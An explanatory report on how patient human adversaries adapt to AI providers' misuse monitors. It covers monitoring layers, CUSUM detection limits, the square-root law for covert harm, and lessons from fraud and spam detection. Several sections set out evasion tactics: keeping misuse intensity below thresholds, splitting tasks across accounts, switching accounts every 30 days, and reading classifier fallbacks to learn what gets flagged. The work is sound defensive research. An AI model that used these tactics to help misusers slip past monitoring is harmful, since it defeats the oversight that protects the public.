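# Low-and-slow adversaries who adapt to deployed AI misuse monitors over months

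## What patient adversaries do and what AI misuse monitors watch

Companies that sell access to large language models forbid uses such as fraud, hacking and weapons development, and they run misuse monitors to catch people who break these rules. The simplest monitors judge one request or reply at a time, so they can miss misuse that looks harmless in a single message. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look up suppliers, request price quotes and draft tender documents. Any purchasing office might send such requests, but the manager also wrote briefings to a director about routing goods through third countries to evade European trade controls. The briefings showed that the quote requests were part of a scheme to buy goods with military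 uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic banned the account and set up extra monitoring in case the manager opened another.

### Four properties of a patient adversary

Four properties make this kind of adversary hard to catch, and they are separate from one another.

- Low rate: the actor keeps harmful activity small at any one point where the provider is looking.
- Spread: the actor divides the work among sessions (separate conversations) or accounts. This often involves decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless separately.
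- Adaptation: the actor changes behaviour in response to what the defence does, for instance after a refusal.
- Persistence: the actor comes back after a ban.

Low-and-slow activity stays small enough over a long period to remain below detection thresholds. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse across sessions, applies the term to decomposition in which a user builds up a harmful capability through isolated, benign-looking subtasks. It says the main failure of current detection is "statelessness across sessions", meaning that the monitor starts afresh with each conversation.

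Many real actors have some of these properties but not others. One researcher in Anthropic's report spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning bird flu experiments. The researcher was patient but not quiet, and nothing suggests that they divided the work among accounts. Alibaba's campaign to train its own models on Claude's outputs used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Split equally, that is roughly 800 exchanges per account per day, so the campaign was widely spread but did not have a low rate. The operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude was both persistent and adaptive, returning within days of a ban and then altering the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models. A studio behind a network of dating apps moved fast, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks through AI personas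 that it passed off as human, but the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange".

Each property weakens a different part of the defence. A low rate of activity stays under volume limits, and spreading the work across sessions and accounts defeats monitors that read only one session or account. Adaptation gradually makes fixed rules less effective, and persistence makes bans less useful.

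In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its Astra model, OpenAI expects different mixes of tactics in different fields. In biology and chemistry, it mainly anticipates persistent probing. It worries less about a single answer slipping through, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. In cybersecurity, it warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Such a combination may leave no trail in any single place, whereas persistent probing from one account leaves a trail of repeated attempts there.

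### From one request to an investigation

The first monitors to act are safety classifiers, models that score a single request, response or conversation for harm in the time it takes to produce an answer. At OpenAI, a fast classifier picks out content on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model decides whether the reply belongs to a forbidden category and blocks it if so. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activations and can pause a reply partway through.

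Two-stage monitors are designed to save compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the compute needed to screen a harmless input as that of the first stage plus *f* times that of the second, where *f* is the fraction of harmless inputs that the first stage passes to the second. With a first stage that uses little enough compute, they cut the total more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance on their test data. Their formula omits harmful inputs because they assume these are a negligible share of real traffic.

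Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier fires on a request to Claude Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead, and the user sees the switch. This lets an honest biologist understand why the answer got worse, but it also lets an adaptive adversary know at once that this particular request triggered the classifier.

Anthropic initially tried the alternative in one area, requests to help build frontier language models. According to a passage in the original system card for Fable 5, highlighted by the software developer Simon Willison, the safeguard limited Claude's effectiveness and would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic later replaced it with a fallback to an Opus model, as in other areas. An intermediate option is response steering, described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), in which the system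 adds instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier suspects misuse such as spam or malware. The user then gets a different answer, which reveals less than a refusal does.

Conversation monitors process the exchange as it develops, so they can assess a request in light of earlier turns. A user's attempts to adapt can therefore become evidence of misuse. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for many near-duplicates of requests the model has already refused, and for sudden shifts in a session's apparent purpose. The monitor can also act during the conversation. If it blocks a reply, the user can infer that the conversation has become suspect, but not necessarily which turn was responsible.

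The weakness is that a new conversation starts with no history unless the provider carries something over, which is sometimes technically impossible. OpenAI says that its monitor for misaligned agents (a separate system that looks for models exceeding their instructions) cannot join certain requests into one trajectory because they arrive through its API without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company now gives its misuse monitors more context for accounts it already considers high-risk.

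Account-level monitoring assesses an account's activity over time. One method Anthropic uses is hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Anthropic used this on the version of Claude that operates a computer, and people reviewed the users it flagged before any enforcement. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a set risk threshold to deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer.

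All this happens after at least some of the activity has taken place, and it depends on keeping the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that data is held for 30 days from Fable 5 onward because analysing each interaction and discarding it at once would leave nothing to correlate.

Responses at account level are more varied, and some reveal much less than a refusal. OpenAI may add monitoring, which need not be visible to the user, or move the account to stricter blocking, which the user sees only as more refusals. It may also prompt the user to apply for a trusted access programme, where individuals verify their identity to gain wider use of sensitive capabilities. The prompt suggests which subject raised concern and gives an honest user a way forward. Suspensions and bans are for more serious cases. Anthropic also sends warnings, which for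 API customers depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. A customer who receives a warning can therefore infer that the account's total is too high, while a banned customer learns this too late to keep using the account. Neither a warning nor a ban necessarily identifies the requests that counted.

However, many people can use a single account. One account in Anthropic's report was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) in about an hour. Reviewing that account as one person's activity would have mixed up the customers' intentions. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

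The opposite problem is one actor behind many accounts. Detecting it requires account linking, which means inferring that separate accounts belong to the same operator. Anthropic tied the relay to an account farm it had already banned by finding that both logged in through the same proxies, the intermediate servers that hide where a connection comes from. Accounts can also be linked by content. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. The monitor is stateful, meaning that it keeps evidence from earlier sessions or other accounts and uses it to judge new activity. Linking usually works only after several accounts have been active, although a provider that knows an operator's habits can look for them when new accounts appear. If the provider bans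 a whole group at once, the operator learns that something connected the accounts.

Human investigation is the slowest layer but uncovers the most. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but investigators looked further, partly because the application named a military research institute. They found the platform mentioned earlier, which served dozens of life scientists. They banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and passed their findings to other AI companies and to governments. Publishing a case like this helps other defenders but also shows the operator some of what the investigators knew.

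Some work passes the classifiers by design. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude, largely unimpeded, to study or redesign toxins. The biology classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and an expert's purpose can't be determined from a technical question. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard in such fields. This seems right, and it leaves much of the safeguarding to the slower layers of monitoring.

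### Static evaluation

A static evaluation runs a fixed set of attacks against a fixed defence and reports a success rate. OpenAI's card for Astra includes one under that name. Attacker models wrote prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, that is, to get past their trained refusals, and OpenAI then measured how many of these prompts Astra refused. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Such figures are useful for comparing two models, but using them to predict what a determined person could achieve over several months requires three assumptions, none of which holds in deployment.

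One assumption is that the attacker makes a single attempt. As a crude estimate, if each try has an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. Production classifiers behind the model would lower this figure, while an attacker who learned from each refusal would raise it. OpenAI's multi-turn test is closer to the real situation because the attacker adjusts its strategy as it goes, and the model passes only if it resists all *n* attempts in the attacker's budget.

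Static tests also treat the defence as fixed, though real defences can become stricter or more permissive. OpenAI patches the jailbreaks that its testers find, whereas Anthropic's August 2026 update made its biology classifier more permissive, cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The attacks in static tests are fixed too, and were sometimes designed for a different target. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the people who wrote their test attacks had no knowledge of the detectors under study, so attacks aimed at those detectors might do better.

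The remaining assumption is that failure has no consequences for the attacker. In a test, a refused prompt only counts as a success for the defence. On a live service, it may also leave a record, bring the account closer to a review threshold and eventually lose the attacker the account. Ignoring these consequences makes the defence look weaker than it is, while allowing only one attempt makes it look stronger, so a static score is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a patient adversary can do.

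*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes existing evaluations for concentrating on overt attacks. In the evaluation it proposes instead, the attacker wins only by completing the harmful task undetected, and the defender must flag misuse while keeping the model useful to everyone else.

### Why most alarms are false

That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because misuse of the most serious kind is rare. Two numbers describe a monitor's accuracy. Recall is the share of real misuse that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that it wrongly flags. (Time to detection, meaning how long or how many harmful steps an attacker gets before being flagged, matters as well, since a monitor can have high recall and still be too late.)

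If a service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 900 malicious accounts and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Only about 0.9% of the flags would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, one reviewer would need about eight working years to check them all.

The provider can raise the threshold at which the monitor fires, or pass flagged accounts to a second, more thorough monitor. The table compares the two remedies using invented but plausible figures.

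| Arrangement | Malicious accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor: 90% recall, 0.1% false positives | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Same monitor, higher threshold: 50% recall, 0.001% false positives | 500 | about 1,000 | 33% |
| Original monitor, then a second that keeps 90% of true flags and 1% of false ones | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |

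Both remedies make the alarms more believable, but they also let more malicious accounts through. Those accounts are unlikely to be a random sample. A higher threshold drops the lowest-scoring accounts, which most resemble ordinary customers, and a second monitor never checks accounts the first has cleared. Recall can therefore be 90% overall but much lower for low-and-slow actors.

False flags are a bigger problem when counted by account than by request. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, and its errors are independent, a legitimate customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that banned people on the first flag would soon lose its heaviest users. It has to wait for several flags or a serious one, which leaves room for quiet misuse.

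Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. These figures suggest that the few accounts belonging to patient adversaries are among millions of accounts with more ordinary violations. They do not give a false positive rate, because bans also cover matters such as unsupported locations, and many people never appeal, whether they were banned rightly or wrongly.

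A provider can send a single question to a weaker model on weak evidence, because a mistake there harms an innocent customer far less than closing the account would. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology queries. Classifiers of this sort confined the bird flu researcher's work to Anthropic's weakest class of models. A request for a price quote from a parts distributor falls outside any such margin, so the provider has to rely on account-level thresholds, which it must keep high.

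## How much harm can stay below a detection threshold

A patient adversary can stay just below a high threshold on each day's activity almost indefinitely. A threshold on accumulated evidence is harder to stay under, because weak evidence adds up. Sequential detection, the branch of statistics that looks for changes in data as they arrive, can be used to calculate how fast the evidence adds up, and so how much harm an adversary can do before crossing the threshold.

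### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a provider gives each account one suspicion score a day. For legitimate accounts, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Misuse raises the mean to *e* and leaves the variance unchanged. One score of 1.2 is weak evidence of misuse, since a legitimate account scores at least that high about one day in nine.

The usual measure of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable a score is under misuse than under legitimate use. In this model, a score of x contributes ex − e²/2. The ratios for independent scores multiply, so their logarithms add, and the provider can keep a running total for each account. On average, the total rises under misuse and falls under legitimate use, in both cases by e²/2 a day.

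With a plain total, an account would have a large negative balance after two innocent years, and later misuse would have to cancel that balance before anyone noticed. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, prevents this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. The provider raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*.

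Lowering the threshold *h* shortens the detection delay but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the mean rises by only 0.1 after 500 samples, too little to see in a plot of the data. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 samples after it happens. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

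*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that setting the threshold *h* to ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. Allowing one false alarm per million account-days therefore gives *h* = 13.8. Misuse of intensity *e* raises the total by *e*²/2 a day, so it takes about 2*h*/*e*² days to reach the threshold. This is about 28 days for *e* = 1 and about 440 days for *e* = 0.25, so an adversary who cuts the intensity to a quarter goes undetected for sixteen times as long.

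No other rule does much better than CUSUM with the same scores. Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) showed that, when false alarms are rare, CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case mean delay to a first approximation. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal by this criterion. Both proofs assume that the defender knows the distributions before and after the change, so delays will probably be longer for a real monitor using the same scores.

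A monitor that judges each day separately has to ignore any score below about 4.75 to keep to one false alarm per million account-days. An account with e = 1 would exceed that score on roughly one day in 11,000, so detection would take about 31 years, compared with 28 days for a monitor with memory.

All these delays are first-order approximations. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) uses exact formulas for a version of the model in which evidence arrives continuously, and these give 26 and 410 days. They also show that h = 13.8 is stricter than necessary for weak signals. At e = 0.25, a threshold of 10.35 would still keep false alarms to one per million account-days and would cut the mean delay to about 300 days. Delays in individual cases vary by more than this, with a standard deviation of nearly 40% of the mean.

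### Harm grows with the square root of time

If harm is proportional to *e*, with one unit a day at e = 1, an adversary who lasts 2h/e² days does 2h/e units of harm in total. That is 28 units at e = 1 and 110 units at e = 0.25, so the slower campaign does more harm overall but takes more than a year.

An adversary who wants to last *T* days can choose *e* so that the mean delay equals *T*. The intensity is then √(2h/T) and the total harm is √(2hT), or about 50 units in 90 days and 100 units in 360. Lasting four times as long only doubles the harm, because the daily amount has to fall by half. These totals are somewhat high, because the adversary would lose the account early in about half of cases. To have a 95% chance of lasting the full 90 days, the adversary would have to do roughly a third less harm.

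The formula also implies that a provider should put more effort into better measurement than into fine-tuning the threshold. Tolerating ten times as many false alarms lowers *h* by 2.3 but reduces the harm by only 9%. Cutting false alarms a thousandfold increases the harm by just 22%, which is a good tradeoff when nearly all accounts are legitimate. A score that responds twice as strongly to the same misuse would halve the harm.

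The same square root appears in the theory of covert communication. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider a sender who transmits over a noisy channel while a warden tries to tell whether anyone is transmitting. They prove that in *n* uses of the channel, the sender can reliably convey at most on the order of √n bits while keeping the warden's test close to guesswork. If the sender tries to send more, then as *n* grows, either the warden becomes almost certain to notice or the receiver cannot reliably decode the message.

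This is because the warden's evidence grows with the square of the signal's power, while the information sent grows only in proportion to the power. To keep the total evidence bounded over *n* uses, the sender has to reduce the power of each use in proportion to 1/√n, so the total information sent is proportional to √n. Misuse scores behave the same way, with ordinary variation among customers as the noise.

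The warden examines a block of known length, whereas a provider doesn't know when misuse will start and has to keep watching. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies covertness in this second setting. Its adversary knows γ, the minimum average time between false alarms, and chooses an intensity accordingly. If the intensity is fixed, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. If the adversary reduces e² in proportion to 1/γ, the delay grows in proportion to γ itself. Real alarms then take about as long to arrive as false ones, which makes the detector useless.

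In their continuous-time model, Ramtin and colleagues find that the total harm before detection can grow at most in proportion to √γ. When γ is one million days, their formulas give a maximum of about 770 units, but reaching it would take more than 600 years. A campaign of months would end long before then, so √(2hT) is the more useful figure.

### Spreading the work over many accounts

An adversary with *k* accounts can do *k* times as much harm as an adversary with one, if the provider judges each account separately. Over 90 days, 100 accounts can do about 5,000 units of harm in total.

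If the provider knows that the accounts belong together, it can add up their evidence. Bash and colleagues use the same property in their proof, since relative entropy, the average log-likelihood ratio, adds across independent observations. One hundred accounts produce 100 times as much evidence a day as one, so each has to operate at a tenth of its former intensity for the campaign to last as long. Pooling therefore reduces the total harm by a factor of √k, here 10, to √(2hkT), or about 500 units.

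The grouping can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Suppose the provider's account linking groups 900 legitimate accounts with the 100 malicious ones, and the provider adds up all 1,000 scores. The extra noise raises the limit to about 1,600 units, still less than a third of the limit for separate accounts. Pooling loses its advantage only when the group reaches 10,000 accounts, the square of the number of malicious ones (k²). An alarm on the 1,000-account group is poor grounds for a ban but a better reason to investigate, because nine in ten of its members have done nothing wrong.

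The provider does need an independent reason to group accounts. A service with 100 million accounts has about 10⁶⁴² possible groups of 100. If the provider tested them all, a simple correction to keep the number of false alarms constant would push *h* above 1,400. The harm that could go undetected would return to about 5,000 units, the same as without pooling. Clues such as a shared proxy, or the similar requests that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues use to group accounts, help by shortening the list of candidate groups. With 100 million candidate groups or fewer, the provider could keep *h* = 13.8 and get no more false alarms than from watching every account separately.

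An adversary can also use accounts one after another, since each new account starts with a total of zero unless the provider links it to the old one. Someone who moved to a new, unlinked account every 30 days could do about 29 units of harm on each, or roughly 345 units in 360 days. If the evidence carried over, the limit would be 100 units. An adversary who kept one account could also reach 345 units if the monitor cleared its totals every 30 days, because the square-root limit holds only when the monitor accumulates evidence over the whole campaign.

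### What an attacker can learn from a classifier's answers

The calculation so far assumes that the adversary knows a lot, including the threshold and how each action affects the score. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies how much an attacker can learn by submitting examples to a classifier and seeing only whether it labels them malicious. The attacker needs to find an example that passes and is close to what they wanted to send, which doesn't require reconstructing the classifier.

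Their main results concern linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a cutoff. When the features are continuous, an attacker can get an example past the classifier with a change arbitrarily close to the smallest possible, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When the features are yes-or-no and every change counts equally, the attacker can find a passing example that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. This is surprising because even determining whether a given feature matters is NP-complete in the yes-or-no case, and so probably intractable in general. The attacker can succeed with only partial knowledge of the classifier.

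Lowd and Meek show that arbitrary logical rules can offer better protection, because finding the passing example the attacker most prefers can require an exponential search. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the results that favor the attacker to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region. The attacker again doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary.

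These theorems describe a fixed classifier that gives consistent answers to as many queries as the attacker likes. They don't establish that the same attacks would work on the safety classifiers around a language model, whose inputs are far more complicated. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when a classifier is noisy or its operator retrains it often. A polynomial number of queries can also be large. In their simulations with spam filters, the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list.

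Under account-level monitoring, an attacker's probing queries also count as evidence against the account. The attacker can learn about the threshold only from warnings and bans, and the delays vary so much that estimating their mean to within 10% would take about 14 bans. Knowing the threshold *h* precisely would help little anyway, because the harm depends only on its square root. Knowing which requests raise the score is more useful, and immediate refusals reveal that.

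An attacker who doesn't know how the provider measures suspicion has to leave a margin below the detection threshold. In the work of Bash and colleagues, a sender who knows a minimum level for the warden's noise can send a number of bits proportional to √n, but for a sender who doesn't, that number has to grow more slowly. This uncertainty therefore helps the defender, though it helps less if the attacker can keep operating after losing accounts to experiments.

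### When the assumptions fail

The model also assumes that the provider knows what legitimate activity looks like on each account. Small errors in this baseline can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the provider tunes CUSUM to detect e = 0.25, and a legitimate customer's scores average 0.125 above the assumed baseline. The total then no longer tends to fall, and the mean time to a false alarm drops from about 31 million days to about 3,000. With 100 million such customers, the provider would get over 30,000 false alarms a day.

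Customers' work changes over time, so a provider may have to ignore weak shifts altogether. If an adversary stays below the weakest shift the provider can act on, harm grows in proportion to time, and the square-root limit no longer applies. If that minimum were e = 1, an adversary just below it could do nearly 360 units of harm in 360 days. Updating the baseline from the account's recent history would avoid flagging honest customers whose work has changed, but slow misuse would also gradually become part of the baseline. Small changes are easier to detect in an account that performs one narrow, repetitive task, because its scores vary little.

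Scores on successive days may also be correlated, since people work on the same project for weeks. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, in which the delay depends on how much new information each observation adds. If scores on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5 that fades steadily as the days get further apart, each day adds a third as much information about a lasting shift as it would if the scores were independent, and delays triple. Similarly, if a classifier misjudges one kind of legitimate request, it will make the same mistake on every account that sends it, so pooling the accounts' scores will not average the error away.

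CUSUM also needs a value for *e*, which the adversary chooses. A rule tuned to *e* = 1 would take more than 20 years to detect misuse at *e* = 0.25, because its total falls by an average of 0.25 a day even while the misuse continues. Lorden tested all plausible intensities and used whichever fit the data best, which gives the same delay as a correctly tuned rule, to a first approximation. Xie and colleagues point out that this usually requires going back over past observations, so the provider would have to store them. A less demanding option is to run several CUSUM totals side by side, each tuned to a different intensity.

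How much harm can stay below the threshold depends most on how harm relates to suspicion. Ramtin and colleagues examine cases where harm grows as different powers of the statistical difference between misuse and normal activity. They find that slow attacks gain more when the power is lower. The table applies this to a single account with h = 13.8. The rows use different units, but their growth from 90 to 360 days can be compared.

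| Harm per day | Total in 90 days | Total in 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to √e | 67 | 189 |
| Proportional to e | 50 | 100 |
| Proportional to e² | 28 | 28 |

In the bottom row, the adversary gains nothing by being patient. This row might fit an operation that does little damage until it reaches a large scale, when it is also conspicuous. The top row is closer to expert advice, where a few well-chosen answers may provide much of the benefit.

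Some harmful activity may not raise the score at all. A monitor that received only the Moscow procurement manager's quote requests could have run forever without accumulating evidence. Something similar can happen in covert communication. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the square-root law for a broad class of channels, provided that no mixture of active signals can imitate silence. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a survey, cites a channel based on the timing of items in a queue, where a sender with a long enough secret key can communicate covertly at a constant rate. A provider facing this kind of misuse has to measure something else, such as the briefings in the Moscow case.

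The square-root formula counts every unit of harm equally, but some harms need only one success. Suppose an adversary makes one attempt a day to obtain a working cyberattack tool, with a 1% chance of success at e = 1 and a proportionally smaller chance at lower intensities. Over the 28 days before detection, the chance of at least one success is about 24%. At e = 0.25, each attempt has only a 0.25% chance, but the adversary can make about 440 attempts before detection, which raises the overall chance to 67%. An alarm after the successful attempt can help with the response but cannot undo the disclosure. When misuse is complete within a day, the score would have to shift by more than five standard deviations for the total to reach the threshold that day on average, so the provider depends mainly on blocking the individual reply.

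## What fraud detection has learned about opponents who adapt

The CUSUM calculations assume that misuse looks the same from day to day. Fraudsters and spammers change their behaviour once a classifier starts to catch them, and banks, email providers and social networks have run classifiers against them for more than twenty years.

### Spam filtering as a game

Most machine learning assumes that the data do not change in response to the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) instead treats classification as a game between two players. The classifier labels each item malicious or innocent, gaining from correct labels and losing from mistakes. The adversary can alter malicious items before the classifier receives them. It gains a fixed amount for each malicious item that passes, but loses something with each alteration. The adversary therefore looks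 for the change that gets an item through with the smallest loss, and makes it only if that loss is smaller than the gain. A spammer, for instance, won't disguise an advertisement so heavily that it stops selling the product.

Finding an equilibrium of this game is generally intractable, so Dalvi and colleagues had the players take turns. First, a standard filter learns from email that spammers haven't yet disguised. The spammer then responds with the disguises that get past it with the least effort. Finally, the defender switches to an adversary-aware filter, which also estimates the probability that a message is a disguised version of spam the first filter would have caught.

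They tested this on the archive of a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed.

| What the spammer may do | Standard filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

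When the spammer could add words, the standard filter went from catching four-fifths of the spam to catching none. The adversary-aware filter restored the original performance almost exactly. Swapping words for synonyms helped the spammer less against the standard filter, but the adversary-aware filter recovered less of the loss. That is a bad sign for misuse monitors, because language models have made rewording very easy.

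The experiment assumes that each player knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic, so they studied attackers who have to learn by sending queries. The assumption also helps the adversary-aware filter, because it can be designed for the disguises the spammer is expected to use.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped counting them as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and the next filter counted them as such evidence again. Retraining on the latest data alone can therefore bring back a weakness that an earlier version had fixed.

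### Labels that arrive late

Concept drift is change over time in the patterns a classifier has learned. Card payments drift because customers shop differently at Christmas and fraudsters invent new schemes. Many learning methods can adapt to drift, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods do not account for changes that the classifier itself causes.

Following drift also requires recent examples with correct labels, which are scarce. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They modelled how their industrial partner, a payment company, operates. A classifier ranks each day's authorised payments by risk, and investigators phone the holders of the 100 riskiest cards. One of the datasets has about 180,000 payments a day, so the investigators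 can check only a tiny fraction. The other labels come from customers who dispute a payment. The company treats a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set time, which the experiments put at 7 or 15 days.

The delay makes the classifier worse. A hypothetical model that received every label immediately gave more precise alerts than a similar model whose labels came a week late. The investigators' labels are recent, but they cover only payments that the classifier had already flagged as suspicious. A new kind of fraud that scores low gets no quick label, so the classifier has little chance to learn about it until customers complain.

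Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases it underrepresents. Here the correction made the alerts less precise, apparently because it reduced the weight of the payments most likely to be fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did better by training one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaging their scores. To test this under sudden drift, they joined payments from non-consecutive months into ten short streams. The share of fraudulent cards among those checked fell by 7.7% after the join, compared with 12.5% for a classifier that used only delayed labels. These losses are modest, but the payments were historical, so no fraudster could respond to the new classifiers.

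Statistics on all traffic can also hide drift in the small share that is fraudulent. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) measured how much the importance of a model's features changed from month to month. The change was more than three times as large for fraudulent payments as for payments overall, but a company can measure the change for fraud only after it learns which payments were fraudulent.

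### Why random splits flatter a detector

Researchers usually test a classifier on data held back from training. If they choose that data at random, the classifier trains on some frauds that happened after those in the test, so it has already been trained on tactics that would have been new to it in deployment. A random split can also put payments from one fraud campaign, or even one card, in both the training and test data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed the card's identifier from their data because a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise cards already used for fraud, which a real company would have blocked.

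The error is common. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025), a review of card-fraud studies, found that most of them did not separate training and test data by time. *ChequeMark* (2026), a study of cheque fraud, acknowledges that its random split has the same flaw.

*ERP-RiskBench* (Mishra, 2026) used data that included real procurement records, card payments and simulated fraud. Its main tests kept records in time order and never divided a vendor's records between training and test data. These and other precautions against leakage, in which information from the test data reaches training, noticeably lowered inflated accuracy estimates. Performance can also fall sharply over time. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), average precision, which measures how well a model ranks illicit transactions above legitimate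 ones, was 0.925 in validation but 0.537 on a later period. Illicit transactions were also rarer in later periods, which lowers average precision even if the model distinguishes them equally well, so drift in tactics probably explains only part of the drop.

A realistic test trains a model on earlier data and evaluates it on later data. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* adds a gap between the two periods equal to the label delay, because a deployed model would not yet have labels from that gap. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that a single snapshot of data cannot show drift, however researchers split it. The same is true of jailbreaks that testers collected in one week.

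### Fraud that unfolds over time

Some fraud is visible only in a sequence of events. People with stolen card numbers often make small purchases to find out which cards still work, and larger purchases follow. In bust-out fraud, an account holder borrows and repays reliably for months to earn a higher credit limit, then spends up to the limit and never repays. Mishra's simulated data include a procurement version of decomposition, in which an employee splits a purchase into parts each too small to need approval.

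Bust-out fraud works because the lender treats past good behaviour as evidence of future good behaviour. CUSUM's reset to zero stops good behaviour from offsetting later suspicion, but it doesn't remove any privileges the account has gained. An AI provider that relaxed its safeguards for customers with long clean records would therefore be exposed in the same way as a lender.

Fraud systems include history in the score by adding features such as average spending, the number of payments that day and the place of the last purchase. Jurgovsky (2019) explores context from both the sequence of payments and the user in *Context-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection*. However, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier still ranks each payment separately, so a card with several moderately risky payments raises no alert until one of them is among the riskiest of the day. They suggest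 adding a feature that tracks recent scores, which would make the system a simple stateful monitor.

Much card fraud also comes in quick bursts. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that in a widely used public dataset, 37.5% of consecutive frauds are less than a minute apart. If the 492 frauds were scattered at random over the dataset's two days, the figure would be about 16%. A detector may do well on such data partly because it picks up bursts, which a low-and-slow adversary avoids.

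### The cycle of attack and mutation

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), described the system that Facebook used to check 25 billion actions a day for phishing, spam and fake accounts. They divide the contest into four phases:

- Attack: the attacker operates before anyone has noticed.
- Detect: the defender has noticed but is still preparing a response.
- Defence: the response works, and the attacker has not yet realised this.
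- Mutate: the attacker knows and is looking for a way around it.

The attacker benefits from the first two phases, Attack and Detect, and the defender benefits from the last two, Defence and Mutate. The defender should therefore shorten the first two and lengthen the last two until the cycle is no longer profitable for the attacker.

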